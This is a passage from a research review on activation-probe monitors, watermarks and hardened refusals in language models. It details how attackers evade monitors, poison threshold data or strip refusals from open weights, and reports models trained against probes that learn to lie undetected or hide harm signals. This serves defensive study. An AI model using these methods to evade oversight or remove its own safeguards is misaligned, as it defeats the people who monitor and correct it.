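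A provider should not plan for the headline rate of 37%, because attackers who ignored the monitor evaded it 68% of the time, and any attacker can use that simpler method. If each attacker chose the better of the two methods, 68% of harmful responses would escape the watermark and 88–93% would escape the others, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one. Some of the gap between 68% and 37% may come from measurement, because the non-adaptive test selected prompts that had produced harmful answers from the original model, and the watermarked model may not have answered all of them harmfully.

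The key also doesn't help when the model fails to detect that a response is harmful. It only changes where the model records harm, so an undetected harmful response would leave a weak mark under any key. Aremu and colleagues believe this explains why some prompts work across keys. They also tested 1,000 candidate prompts against four keys at once. Only 16 evaded all four, and 6 of those 16 then evaded a fifth. They report an overall success rate of 0.6%, but an attacker could do the filtering in private and send only the 16, so the provider would face a rate closer to 38%, with a wide margin of error.

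These attackers had the original open model and unlimited use of the hosted one, but never saw whether the monitor had flagged them. That fits a company that serves an open-weight model and monitors it silently. Users of a closed model have less access. In a test closer to their situation, the attacker prepared prompts on a watermarked Mistral model and sent them to the Qwen model. For the type of attack in the table, 32% of the prompts produced a harmful answer from the Qwen model without a watermark. On the watermarked version, 0.5% produced a harmful answer that went undetected. For translated requests, again a weak point, the figures were 24% and 13%.

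The watermark may be more useful for finding persistent misusers than for stopping single requests. If each harmful response has a 68% chance of escaping detection and the chances are independent, someone who obtains five such responses has about a 15% chance of never being flagged. With an ordinary probe, which has a 93% escape rate, the chance is about 70%. However, a user with one reliable technique would do better than these figures suggest, and some attackers may need only one answer.

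The method adds very little computation to each response, but the provider has to retrain the model, which took about four hours on one graphics processor. Scores fell by 2.2 percentage points on a coding test and by 1.3–1.7 points on two math tests, while scores on two broader reasoning tests hardly changed. If a key leaked, the provider would have to retrain the model with a new one. The method gives no lasting protection to a model whose watermarked weights are public, because anyone holding them could look for the direction that separates harmful responses from benign ones.

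A provider can also give each policy its own direction, so that a flag shows which policy the response violated. In a test, the model had memorized private details about 20 invented people. When a response revealed one person's details, the monitor identified that person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

### Reading the answer as well as the request

One reason to keep monitoring while the model writes is that an attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the answer has to contain the harmful content to be useful. The harm signal can also return during the answer, as it did in Chua and colleagues' experiments. The Gemini tests covered only monitors that read the input, and Kramár and colleagues call output monitoring an important next step.

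Mitra's *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposed using a linear probe to check the first few generated tokens and stopping the answer if the probe flagged them. The paper reported that on a Llama model the probe caught every case in two adaptive tests but only 65% in a third. On a Mistral model, it reportedly caught none of the adaptive attacks. In November 2026 Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code left the paper's empirical results unsupported. The figures are therefore not evidence for or against the method.

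The remaining argument is theoretical. If a defense decides whether to act by comparing the activation at one layer with a benign reference, it will miss any attack whose activation falls within that reference, whether it checks once or at every token. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that such attacks exist for a particular model or are easy to find. The argument also seems to apply to Mitra's own probe, which reads one layer. It still applies when a probe reads the answer instead of the request, although the probe then has different information.

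Better evidence comes from He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Their probe scores exchanges about chemical and biological weapons token by token as the model answers. They tested it on models retrained to communicate in ciphers that replace individual characters. Probes trained before the models were retrained still separated harmful from harmless exchanges with an AUROC of about 0.99. The cipher hid the meaning from anyone reading the text, but the model still had to process that meaning to reply.

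A user of a hosted model could attempt this only if the provider offered retraining. The cipher also wasn't designed to fool the probe, so the test represents the first level of adversary. He and colleagues have not yet shown how the probe would perform against someone who knew about it.

Aremu and colleagues found that giving later tokens more weight consistently improved detection, but their final score is available only when the response is complete. A provider can use it in a later review of the account, but not to stop the answer midway. The probe from He and colleagues updates its score as the answer appears, so a provider could interrupt the answer, although the user may already have seen the beginning.

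### Combining layers, tokens and monitors

Reading several layers appears to help because the attacker has to make all of them look normal at once, but the choice of layers still matters. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a second probe on an early layer of Vicuna. It separated two harmless collections of prompts (AUROC 0.87) better than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones (0.64), so it was mostly detecting the topic. When they attacked the two probes together, 75% of attempts succeeded, compared with 73% against the middle-layer probe alone. Adding a layer therefore gains little if the two probes have separate thresholds and the attacker can satisfy both.

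Combining evidence from many parts of a model also helps if an attack suppresses the harm signal in only some of them. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that signals of harm can persist in some parts even when an attack succeeds. Its detector selects the parts that best separate harmful from benign prompts and combines the strongest signals.

The probe from He and colleagues uses every layer and averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens. During training, the score for an exchange is the average of its eight highest windows. This is meant to keep one alarming word from deciding the result, but the protection is limited because neighboring windows overlap and a single extreme token raises 16 of them. Training also discourages uneven scores in harmless exchanges. Compared with earlier probes that also score text as it appears, the design raised the share of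 harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate by about 36%.

Averaging over a whole response makes a monitor harder to evade with a few well-chosen words, but it brings back the dilution problem that made simple probes miss attacks in long prompts. Aremu and colleagues typically limited responses to 256 tokens. A short harmful passage in an answer of several thousand tokens could be harder for their monitor to detect.

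In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the strongest safeguard was a separate language model with 8 billion parameters that checked requests and answers. In the first search, 3% of attacks got past it. The second attacker tried a thirtieth as many candidates but succeeded 19% of the time, so the 3% depended on the kind of attack. All seven safeguards together let through 2%, but the combined system refused 83% of the benign prompts in the matched set, compared with 8% for Vicuna alone.

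A provider also cannot calculate the strength of a combination from separate tests. Based on which requests had defeated each safeguard separately, the six safeguards other than the language model should have let through 47% of attacks when combined, but they let through 57%. The adapted prompts all scored below the probe's threshold, so a cascade that passed low-scoring requests without running the language model on them could have lost most of the protection its second stage offered.

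### Tampering with updates and reference data

Some attackers can evade a monitor without disguising their requests, by contaminating the benign prompts that the provider stores to reset the monitor's threshold. With a 1% false positive rate and 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores. When Shire and Kim contaminated 1% of the stored prompts, the monitor flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

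Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controlled an update to the model itself. In three of five runs, this attacker reduced detection of one of the three targeted categories of harm without triggering a check on the AUROC or on the estimated false positive rate. A check using labeled harmful prompts from all three categories caught each case, but they added it after seeing the results.

Users of a hosted model can't normally do either, but an employee, a data supplier or whoever produces the update might. A company that builds its service on someone else's open-weight model is more exposed, because it doesn't control how the developer trains each new version. The company can protect itself by restricting who may change the stored prompts and by testing the monitor on labeled examples of every category of harm after each update.

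## Experiments that train a model against a probe

Developers can also train a model to lower a probe's score for harm or dishonesty. But the model may keep misbehaving while its activations or wording change enough to lower the score, leaving the developer with a bad model and a probe that no longer detects the misbehavior. In experiments on small open models, probes that stayed fixed during training were easy to evade when the model could adjust its activations directly against them. Training against probes that researchers kept refitting made the models less harmful and more honest, and new probes could still detect harm afterward, but the safety gains were easy to undo.

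### Reasons to train on a probe's score

Most safety training rewards answers that a person or another program rates highly, so it can reward convincing lies. If a model's activations differ when it lies, training with a probe could penalize lies that a rater would miss.

Probes are also cheap. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to retract or correct its own false claims, using probes to grade each attempt. They estimate that the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with about $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims by searching the web. Using probe scores to choose among 256 attempted corrections also gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than having Gemma grade the same attempts in text.

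The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The rest depended on probes that kept running and prompted the model to correct itself.

### How a model could hide from the probe

Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average, benign ones score −2, and the probe flags anything above 0. Training against the probe could lower the scores by making the model stop giving harmful answers. It could also shift every activation by the same amount, so that harmful answers score −2 and benign ones −6. The probe would then flag nothing, although the model's answers hadn't changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the score stops being a good measure of harmfulness once training targets it.

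How easily this happens depends on how the probe's score is used in training. The most direct method is to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the score (the gradient) and change the weights accordingly. Every update then pushes the activations along the probe's direction. A developer can instead use the score only to reward finished answers, which shows which answers scored well but not how to move the activations. If, in addition, the probe reads only a frozen copy of the original model, changes to the trained model's activations don't affect the score, and the model can lower it only by writing different text.

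### The dispute over training on internals

In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Wehner and Fritz (2025) cite the phrase in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* when describing the concern that models will learn to evade the tools researchers use to inspect them.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) that the question needs experiments. He points out that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behavior, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept this for a model's answers but forbid it for its activations. Activations might reveal things that answers can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching.

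Nanda also argues that training tends to take the easiest route. A probe has to be very robust if evading it is the only way to do well on a task, but if the model can also do well by behaving better, evasion only has to be the harder of the two.

The best counterargument, which Nanda acknowledges, is that developers need interpretability as a test they haven't trained on. One commenter on the post explained that a developer who trains only on answers can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. After training on the activations too, the developer can't tell whether a clean result means the model is behaving well or hiding the signal. The commenter also worried that companies would assume a useful method was safe until someone proved that it made models hide signals. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, so a model that defeats linear probes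 might not defeat the others, and that nobody has yet built a lie detector Nanda would trust as a test.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a good detector would remain after training. Nanda predicted that refitting the probe regularly during training would probably make the method work better, but would also push the model toward representations that no probe could easily read. If the probe were frozen instead, a developer could probably just fit a new one after training. In the comments, Nanda added that repeated refitting would "eventually" break probing.

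### Frozen and updated probes

Later in 2026, researchers in Zurich and Tübingen compared the two approaches in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They started with two models that readily answer harmful requests: an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose refusals they had removed, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from an existing dataset.

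At each of up to 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts. The probe scored every token of the answers, and the training program adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce this loss:

loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) over all tokens + β × KL

Here z is the probe's score for a token, which is positive if the probe classifies the token as harmful. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum before averaging, one with −0.5 adds 0.5, and one with −1 or less adds nothing. This hinge loss has zero gradient for tokens that are already well inside the benign region, but replacing it with a loss whose gradient never reaches zero gave very similar results.

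The KL term penalizes the trained model when its next-token predictions on harmless exchanges differ from the original model's. If the original gives two tokens equal probability and the trained model gives them 60% and 40%, the KL is 0.02. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. The multiplier β was 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral. Because the penalty covers only harmless exchanges, it leaves the model fairly free to change how it responds to harmful ones.

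With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The activations for harmful and benign answers had moved together across the probe's boundary, much as in the example with scores of 2 and −2. Shire and Kim found that ordinary model updates shifted scores similarly, with little effect on their ranking. Resetting the threshold on benign text might therefore have exposed some of this evasion, though the researchers didn't try it.

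For the updated probes, the researchers ran the same labeled answers through the changed model after every step and continued training each probe on the new activations. The probes' directions rotated by up to about 90° during training, and this time the model's behavior changed. The researchers tested the results on 40 new harmful requests, both as written and under two known attacks.

| Model | Harmfulness on direct requests | Higher score of the two attacks |
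|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| After training on a frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| After training on an updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| After training on 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Original Llama 3, for comparison | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Mistral | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| After training on a frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| After training on an updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 |
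| After training on 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The 16 probes read a nonlinear transformation of the activations, and the set flags a token if any one probe does. Whether the researchers updated the probes mattered much more than the number of probes or their design.

The attack results are the weakest part of this evidence. Neither attack was adaptive, as the researchers acknowledge, and one was a poor test of the Llama model. That attack lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.34 before any probe training, making a fully compliant model less useful to the attacker.

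They also compared probe training with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With 750 pairs, DPO lowered Mistral's score on direct requests to 0.15, but it was still 0.66 under one of the attacks. On Mistral, DPO matched the probe method's balance of safety and general ability only with 5,000 pairs.

For these comparisons, the researchers kept only versions of each model that retained at least 95% of its average score on three tests of general ability. Two of the tests had just 100 questions each, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. The instruction-following score of the Llama models trained against updated probes fell from 0.58 to 0.51, which could be noise or a real decline in ability.

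### What the trained models answered

The loss rewards low probe scores but does not describe a good answer, and the models' answers reflected this. At most 1% of the answers from the selected models were explicit refusals. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as slang for something delicious. Other answers seemed to comply but contained nothing usable, or changed the subject. Many answers, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text, such as one sentence repeated over and over or a long list of numbers with nothing beside them.

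A broken answer keeps dangerous information from a user about as well as a refusal does. But it is worse for someone with a legitimate question, who gets no explanation and may not realize a safeguard was involved. The researchers report that the trained models refused at most 6% of safe prompts that sound dangerous. That figure may understate the problem, because a model that almost never refuses could still give these users an answer about something else.

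The honesty experiment produced better text. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, against probes for dishonesty. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. In one example, the original model wrote an article with invented whistleblowers claiming that the Tyrannosaurus rex was a hoax, while a trained version objected that the dinosaur was real.

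The researchers chose the best version of each model using the same 100 prompts on which they reported its honesty, which favors versions that scored well by luck. Luck alone can't explain a gain of 28 percentage points, but the true honesty score is probably somewhat below 0.75. MASK also measures only whether a model contradicts its own stated belief, so a model can score as more honest without becoming more accurate.

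### Whether new probes still work afterward

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models trained against updated probes. The new probes detected harm with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 before training, and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before. On three other collections of harmful and benign text, the new harm probes reached 0.91–1.00.

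Nanda was right that refitting makes the training more effective, but the predicted loss of readable representations did not appear. However, Nanda's claim was about what happens eventually, and the experiment was short. It ran for 50 steps with 16 prompts each, or 800 answers in total, far fewer than a leading developer would use. The one hint of such a loss was that some of the later layers became harder to read when the researchers discarded the probe after every step and fitted a new one from scratch.

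The main test also used answers from an existing dataset, so it shows only that the trained model still represents harm when it processes those answers. A model that had learned to phrase its own harmful answers in ways the probe misses could pass this test. On MASK itself, new honesty probes scored only 0.73 before any training and 0.69–0.72 after it, so they were never very good at detecting the kind of dishonesty that the training reduced.

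Before the Llama model with its refusals removed was trained against the probe, a linear probe detected harm in it with an AUROC of 0.89. Removing refusals had therefore left much of the harm signal in place for a hosting company to monitor, which is expected if harm and refusal have separate directions. The researchers don't give a figure for the original Llama model, so it isn't clear whether the removal weakened the signal at all.

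### Refusal removal and further training

The researchers also tried to remove refusals from the trained models, using the same automated tool that had prepared the Llama model. Harmfulness changed by between −0.03 and +0.07 in the four models trained on updated probes, but rose from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama 3 model.

The tool may have failed partly because these models hardly ever refuse, which left it little to remove. It looks for a refusal direction and judges its success by counting refusals. The result shows that a standard tool fails against an unusual safeguard, and the safeguard is useful until someone builds a tool for it. The changes are also smaller than the measurement error. On the same 40 requests, the researchers report scores of both 0.05 and 0.13 for the Llama model trained on 16 probes. Models trained on probes that the researchers refitted from scratch did worse,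 with increases of 0.18–0.22 in three of four cases.

Further training removed the protection, even when it used only harmless conversations. After training on harmless conversations, the score of the Llama model trained on 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama 3 model's score rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. When the training data included harmful conversations, every model became harmful. The researchers suggest that new training easily overrides the small set of weights they had added, but they did not test this. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because people who adapt a model to their own data could remove its safeguards by accident. A provider that hosts its own model controls any further training and can measure harmfulness again afterward.

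### When training produces honesty and when it produces evasion

The frozen probes in the Llama and Mistral experiments failed because gradients passed through them and the models could shift their activations. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, prevented this by using their lie detector only to label training examples and always running it on the original model's activations. A model could then evade the detector only by choosing different words, and some models did.

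Their examples pair a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. A lie that the detector misses earns a reward of 2, the truth earns 1, and a lie that the detector catches earns −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies at random, the average reward for lying is:

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Lying has a higher expected reward than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. Yet with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out its own answers, over 85% of answers were deceptive once the detector caught less than about 75% of lies. The models must have found kinds of lies that the detector tended to miss.

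Three things made honesty more likely, the first of which was a more sensitive detector. In one comparison, models trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies were deceptive in 8% of their answers, while those trained with one that caught 57% were deceptive in 93%. But catching more lies also means flagging more truthful answers. A detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and 91% when it flagged 1%. In Cundy and Gleave's scheme, an expensive human reviewer checks every flagged answer, so a developer trying to save money would be drawn to a threshold that flags fewer answers, which is more likely to teach the model to evade the detector.

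A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, weak penalties led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while strong ones brought deception close to zero. The third factor was how much the model could experiment during training. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the model can't learn by trial and error which lies succeed. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

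Many of the evasive models' lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of these lies but also produced more false positives.

Wehner and Fritz also found that the training method matters, though they used a model with only 1 billion parameters, ran each experiment once and describe their results as noisy. They used DPO to reduce toxic replies, choosing the preferred answers with either a probe or a separate text classifier. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 11% with the classifier. New probes fitted after training had an AUROC of 0.93 on the probe-trained model and 0.77 on the classifier-trained model. If that result holds up, avoiding probes during training doesn't guarantee that they will work afterward.

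Adding the probe's score directly to the loss, so that gradients passed through it, helped little. Training on toxic comments raised toxicity from 22% to 38%, and the probe penalty reduced that only to 35%. New probes still reached 0.96–0.97.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same question in 2026 for models that learn to write code and can cheat to earn their reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites their work and Cundy and Gleave's as evidence that the outcome depends on the detector, the training method and the penalty for drift. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports their finding that, after reinforcement learning, new probes trained to recognize cheating in code could still do so, while new probes for deception in general did much worse. A provider would therefore do better to test its monitor on the specific misuse it wants to catch than to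 rely on a general-purpose monitor.

*Honesty Is a Race* also cites evidence that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable when its score guides the training, provided that no gradient passes through the probe. This evidence supports Nanda's view that such training is less worrying, and counts against a commenter's expectation that it would defeat more probes. Prasad and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training and worked essentially as well on the trained model afterward, though the team warns that more training could change this.

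The probe's design may also matter. Wehner and Fritz report that Gupta and Jenner, in a reinforcement learning study from the same year, found that ordinary linear probes were vulnerable to evasion, while probes that use attention or take the highest token score were resistant.

A probe can fail without the model having hidden anything. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a 2026 paper on truth probes, the probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing, after training that rewarded deception. A score below chance can arise without any loss of information. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a probe has learned to detect the one the model is supposed to give. In honest settings that is the true answer, so the probe looks like a truth detector. When the instructions call for a lie, the probe picks the false answer every time and scores below chance,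 even if the model still represents the truth elsewhere.

These developers were all trying to improve model behavior, and any evasion that resulted was accidental. Studies reviewed by Shire and Kim show that people who control a model's training can also deliberately teach it to lower a monitor's reading.

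## Experiments on making refusal harder to remove from open weights

Developers can make refusals much harder for the usual tools to remove, but the protection is partial. INSEP, a defense from November 2026, cut the average harm score of eight open models under attack from 0.50 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its designers' only check against retraining, it gave almost no protection. It also hid the difference between harmful and benign requests from the simplest kind of probe, though a better probe could still detect it.

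### One chance to train

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't repair the copies afterward. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has the weights and unlimited computing time, and who keeps whichever attack works best. The developer trains the model once, before release, without knowing which prompts the attacker will use. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) also assumes that the attacker knows which defense the developer used but has no copy of the undefended model.

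These defenses help little if attackers can get an earlier, unprotected copy of the model. Researchers have mostly tested them on models whose ordinary versions are already public, so anyone who wants one of those models without refusals can edit the ordinary version instead. The defenses are therefore useful mainly to a developer releasing a new model, who can keep the unprotected version private.

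### Training refusal to survive an edit

A developer can erase the refusal signal during training and teach the model to refuse without it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this method DeepRefusal in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. In each training pass, they select each layer with probability p, then each token within the selected layers with the same probability, and erase the refusal signal there. When p is 0.5, this erases the signal from about a quarter of the activations. They also train the model to refuse after it has already begun a harmful answer.

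After this training, an attack on the refusal direction succeeded on 0.2% of harmful requests in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, down from 92.5%. The rate fell less in Llama 2, from 90.4% to 36.9%. In a Mistral model, 73.5% of attacks that disguised the request still worked.

Raising p made the attack less successful but made the model refuse more harmless prompts. In a separate comparison on Llama 3, the attack succeeded 73.5% of the time with p at 0.3, 3.3% at 0.5 and never at 1. The model refused about half of a set of harmless prompts with p at 1, compared with 28.5% at 0.5 and 20% when the training erased nothing. DeepRefusal worked only with a refusal direction computed in advance. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, it became unstable and the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time.

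*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two defenses that other researchers had designed to resist retraining. After refusal removal, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the first defense answered 73% of harmful requests, up from 2%. With the second defense, it answered 26%, up from 5%. The second defense also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to 47%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The attack success rates are on the high side because an attack counted as successful if any of up to 96 edits worked on a request.

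Kuo and colleagues then used a method they call abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which trains a model against simulated refusal removal. ART lowered the attack's success rate from 93% to 49% in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 99% to 65% in the Llama model. The Gemma model also refused 11% of harmless instructions after ART, up from none.

Training a model to spread the refusal signal over its whole response can also make refusal harder to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that refusal removal lowered refusal rates by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models. This evidence is thin because, according to Brugere and colleagues, the original evaluation covered one type of attack on three models and did not compare the method with other defenses.

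### Decoy signals

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place but try to mislead anyone who measures it. They repurpose a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output, so that harmful prompts produce a large decoy signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. Suppose the average gap between harmful and benign activations is 1 along the refusal direction and 10 along the decoy direction. The difference of means then points within 6° of the decoy direction and has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the refusal direction.

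The method takes about two minutes on one GPU. It kept the success rate of a standard attack below 10% in six model families, and in Llama 3 cut it from 85.1% to 1.8%. An automated tool that searches for the best edit succeeded 18% of the time, down from 88.7%. But an attacker who kept re-estimating the refusal direction succeeded 65% of the time. Three defenses that require much more training did about as well, with the same attacker succeeding 58–75% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much the attacker's estimate can overlap with the refusal direction, but the proof doesn't cover repeated estimates.

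*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a misleading signal at one layer and a correction at the next, so the model's later computation stays almost unchanged. After an automated search for the most effective edit, four protected models still refused 71.75% of harmful requests on average, compared with 16.25% for the unprotected versions. The attacker used the tool's standard method for estimating the refusal direction, so this result is weak evidence of how well the defense would resist an attack designed for it.

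A third decoy method replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to detect them. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) reports that this raised the post-attack refusal score by only 2.16 points on a Llama model. It raised the score by 14.70 points on a Gemma model, but that model lost more general ability.

All of these decoys interfere with an attacker's estimate of a direction. Young points out that they may become less useful if attackers can remove refusal without estimating a direction, as one newer method already does. Young also tested five pairs of older and newer models and found that refusal was not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

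### INSEP's measure of separability

INSEP tries to shrink the signal itself. An attacker can learn a refusal direction by the difference of means only if harmful and benign activations differ enough along it. Brugere and colleagues measure this difference at each layer:

separability = (m_H − m_B)² / (v_H + v_B)

Here m_H and m_B are the average positions of harmful and benign activations along the difference-of-means direction, and v_H and v_B are the variances of those positions. If the means are 3 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the separability is 2² / 1 = 4. If training moves the means to 2.1 and 1.9 without changing the variances, the separability falls to 0.2² / 1 = 0.04. If the positions follow bell curves, the AUROC falls from about 0.98 to about 0.58, which is not much better than guessing.

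Dividing by the variances stops the model from lowering the measure by making all its activations smaller. If every activation in the first case were half as large, the means would be 1.5 and 0.5, each variance would be 0.125, and the separability would still be 4.

### How INSEP trains a model

Each of the 150 training steps starts with 128 harmful and 128 benign prompts. The program picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, so training concentrates on the differences that remain. To find them, it sorts the prompts along a single axis, where the best choice from each class is always 64 consecutive prompts. Each class has 65 such runs, so the program has only 4,225 pairs to compare, instead of about 10^37 possible subsets per class.

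The program then computes a new difference-of-means direction from the chosen prompts, finds the layer where separability is highest, and adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce it. Recomputing the direction at every step imitates an attacker who measures the direction in the finished model.

A model could reach low separability by losing its ability to recognize harmful requests, so the training also includes three terms that preserve behavior:

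loss = 4(d/d₀) + 4R + 2C + 2P

Here d is the current separability and d₀ is its value before training. In the example above, d/d₀ falls from 1 to 0.01, so the first term falls from 4 to 0.04. R rises if the original model's refusals of harmful requests become less likely. It uses only requests that the original model refused, so it doesn't teach the model any new refusals. C rises if the original model's answers to benign requests become less likely. P rises if the model becomes less likely to refuse after an opening that sounds cooperative.

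Removing the separability term from the loss in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised average harm under attack from 0.06 to 0.25, so the behavior terms alone don't explain the protection.

### Low harm scores from broken models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defenses on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of their five attacks edit the model so that it no longer refuses, and the fifth obtains harmful answers without changing the weights. They trained each defense three times because results vary by chance, and used a classifier to score how harmful the answers were.

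A model can get a low harm score by answering every prompt badly. One defense reduced harm to 0.003 in a small Llama model, but that model refused more than 85% of benign prompts. Another reduced harm to 0.007 in a Gemma model, but that model directly answered only 17% of benign prompts. INSEP could fail in the same way. Without the C term, its average harm in the Qwen model fell from 0.06 to 0.03, but only 59% of the model's responses were coherent.

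*INSEP* therefore ranks defenses by a combined score:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of benign prompts that the model declines. The combined score uses only the weakest of these three behavior measures, so fluent text can't make up for constant refusals. For INSEP on the Qwen model, average harm was 0.075, the weakest measure was 0.936, and the MMLU score didn't drop, so the combined score is (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87.

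### Where INSEP wins and loses

The table gives the combined score averaged over the five attacks, and the score under whichever attack did the most harm. "Best rival" is the highest-scoring of the other six defenses in each case.

| Model | Undefended, average | Best rival, average | INSEP, average | Best rival, worst attack | INSEP, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
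| OLMo-2 1B | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

INSEP has the highest average on every model, but another method does better on Mistral under the worst attack. INSEP also falls slightly behind ART on Mistral, 0.615 to 0.621, when the average includes only attacks that edit the weights. Harm on the protected Mistral model was 0.23–0.37, depending on the attack. INSEP may be weaker on Mistral because it preserves existing refusals and Mistral has fewer of them. Muhamed and colleagues found that a Mistral model of the same size answered 41% of harmful requests before any attack, compared with 4% for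 Llama 3.

On Phi-4, INSEP's main drawback was over-refusal. The protected model refused about 22% of benign prompts, many of which sound harmful, compared with about 10% for the original model.

The comparison may favor INSEP because its designers ran it and had to rebuild three of the rival defenses from published descriptions. Their rebuilt version of refusal feature adversarial training scored below the undefended model on five of the eight models. Muhamed and colleagues tested a released Llama 3 model trained with that method and found that the training cut a standard attack's success rate from 85.1% to 4.4%. The difference could come from the models or from the rebuilding. Poor tuning of the rivals doesn't seem to explain INSEP's lead. Brugere and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four rivals on the Qwen model, and the best rival reached 0.76, below INSEP's 0.86 with default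 settings.

The attackers also learned their directions largely from the same collections of prompts that INSEP trains on. When Brugere and colleagues used a separate collection on the small Llama model, harm was still only 0.03, compared with 0.49 without a defense. A wider search for the refusal signal raised worst-case harm on that model to 0.33, and a version of INSEP with broader coverage and more training steps reduced this to 0.13. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimizes a direction against the protected model, which matters because the decoy defenses did much worse once the attacker adapted.

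### Whether hardening blinds a harm monitor

A company that hosts an open-weight model may monitor it by reading the same difference in activations that INSEP removes. The resulting activations resemble the obfuscated ones that Bailey and colleagues studied, so INSEP could leave a host with a model that refuses reliably but is harder to monitor.

Brugere and colleagues measured this in one layer of the small Llama model. A difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on the original model and 0.488, no better than guessing, on the protected version. But a linear probe that adjusts for noise still scored 0.999 on the protected version. They fitted both probes to the protected model, so a host would probably need to train a new monitor, and could not use the difference of means to do so.

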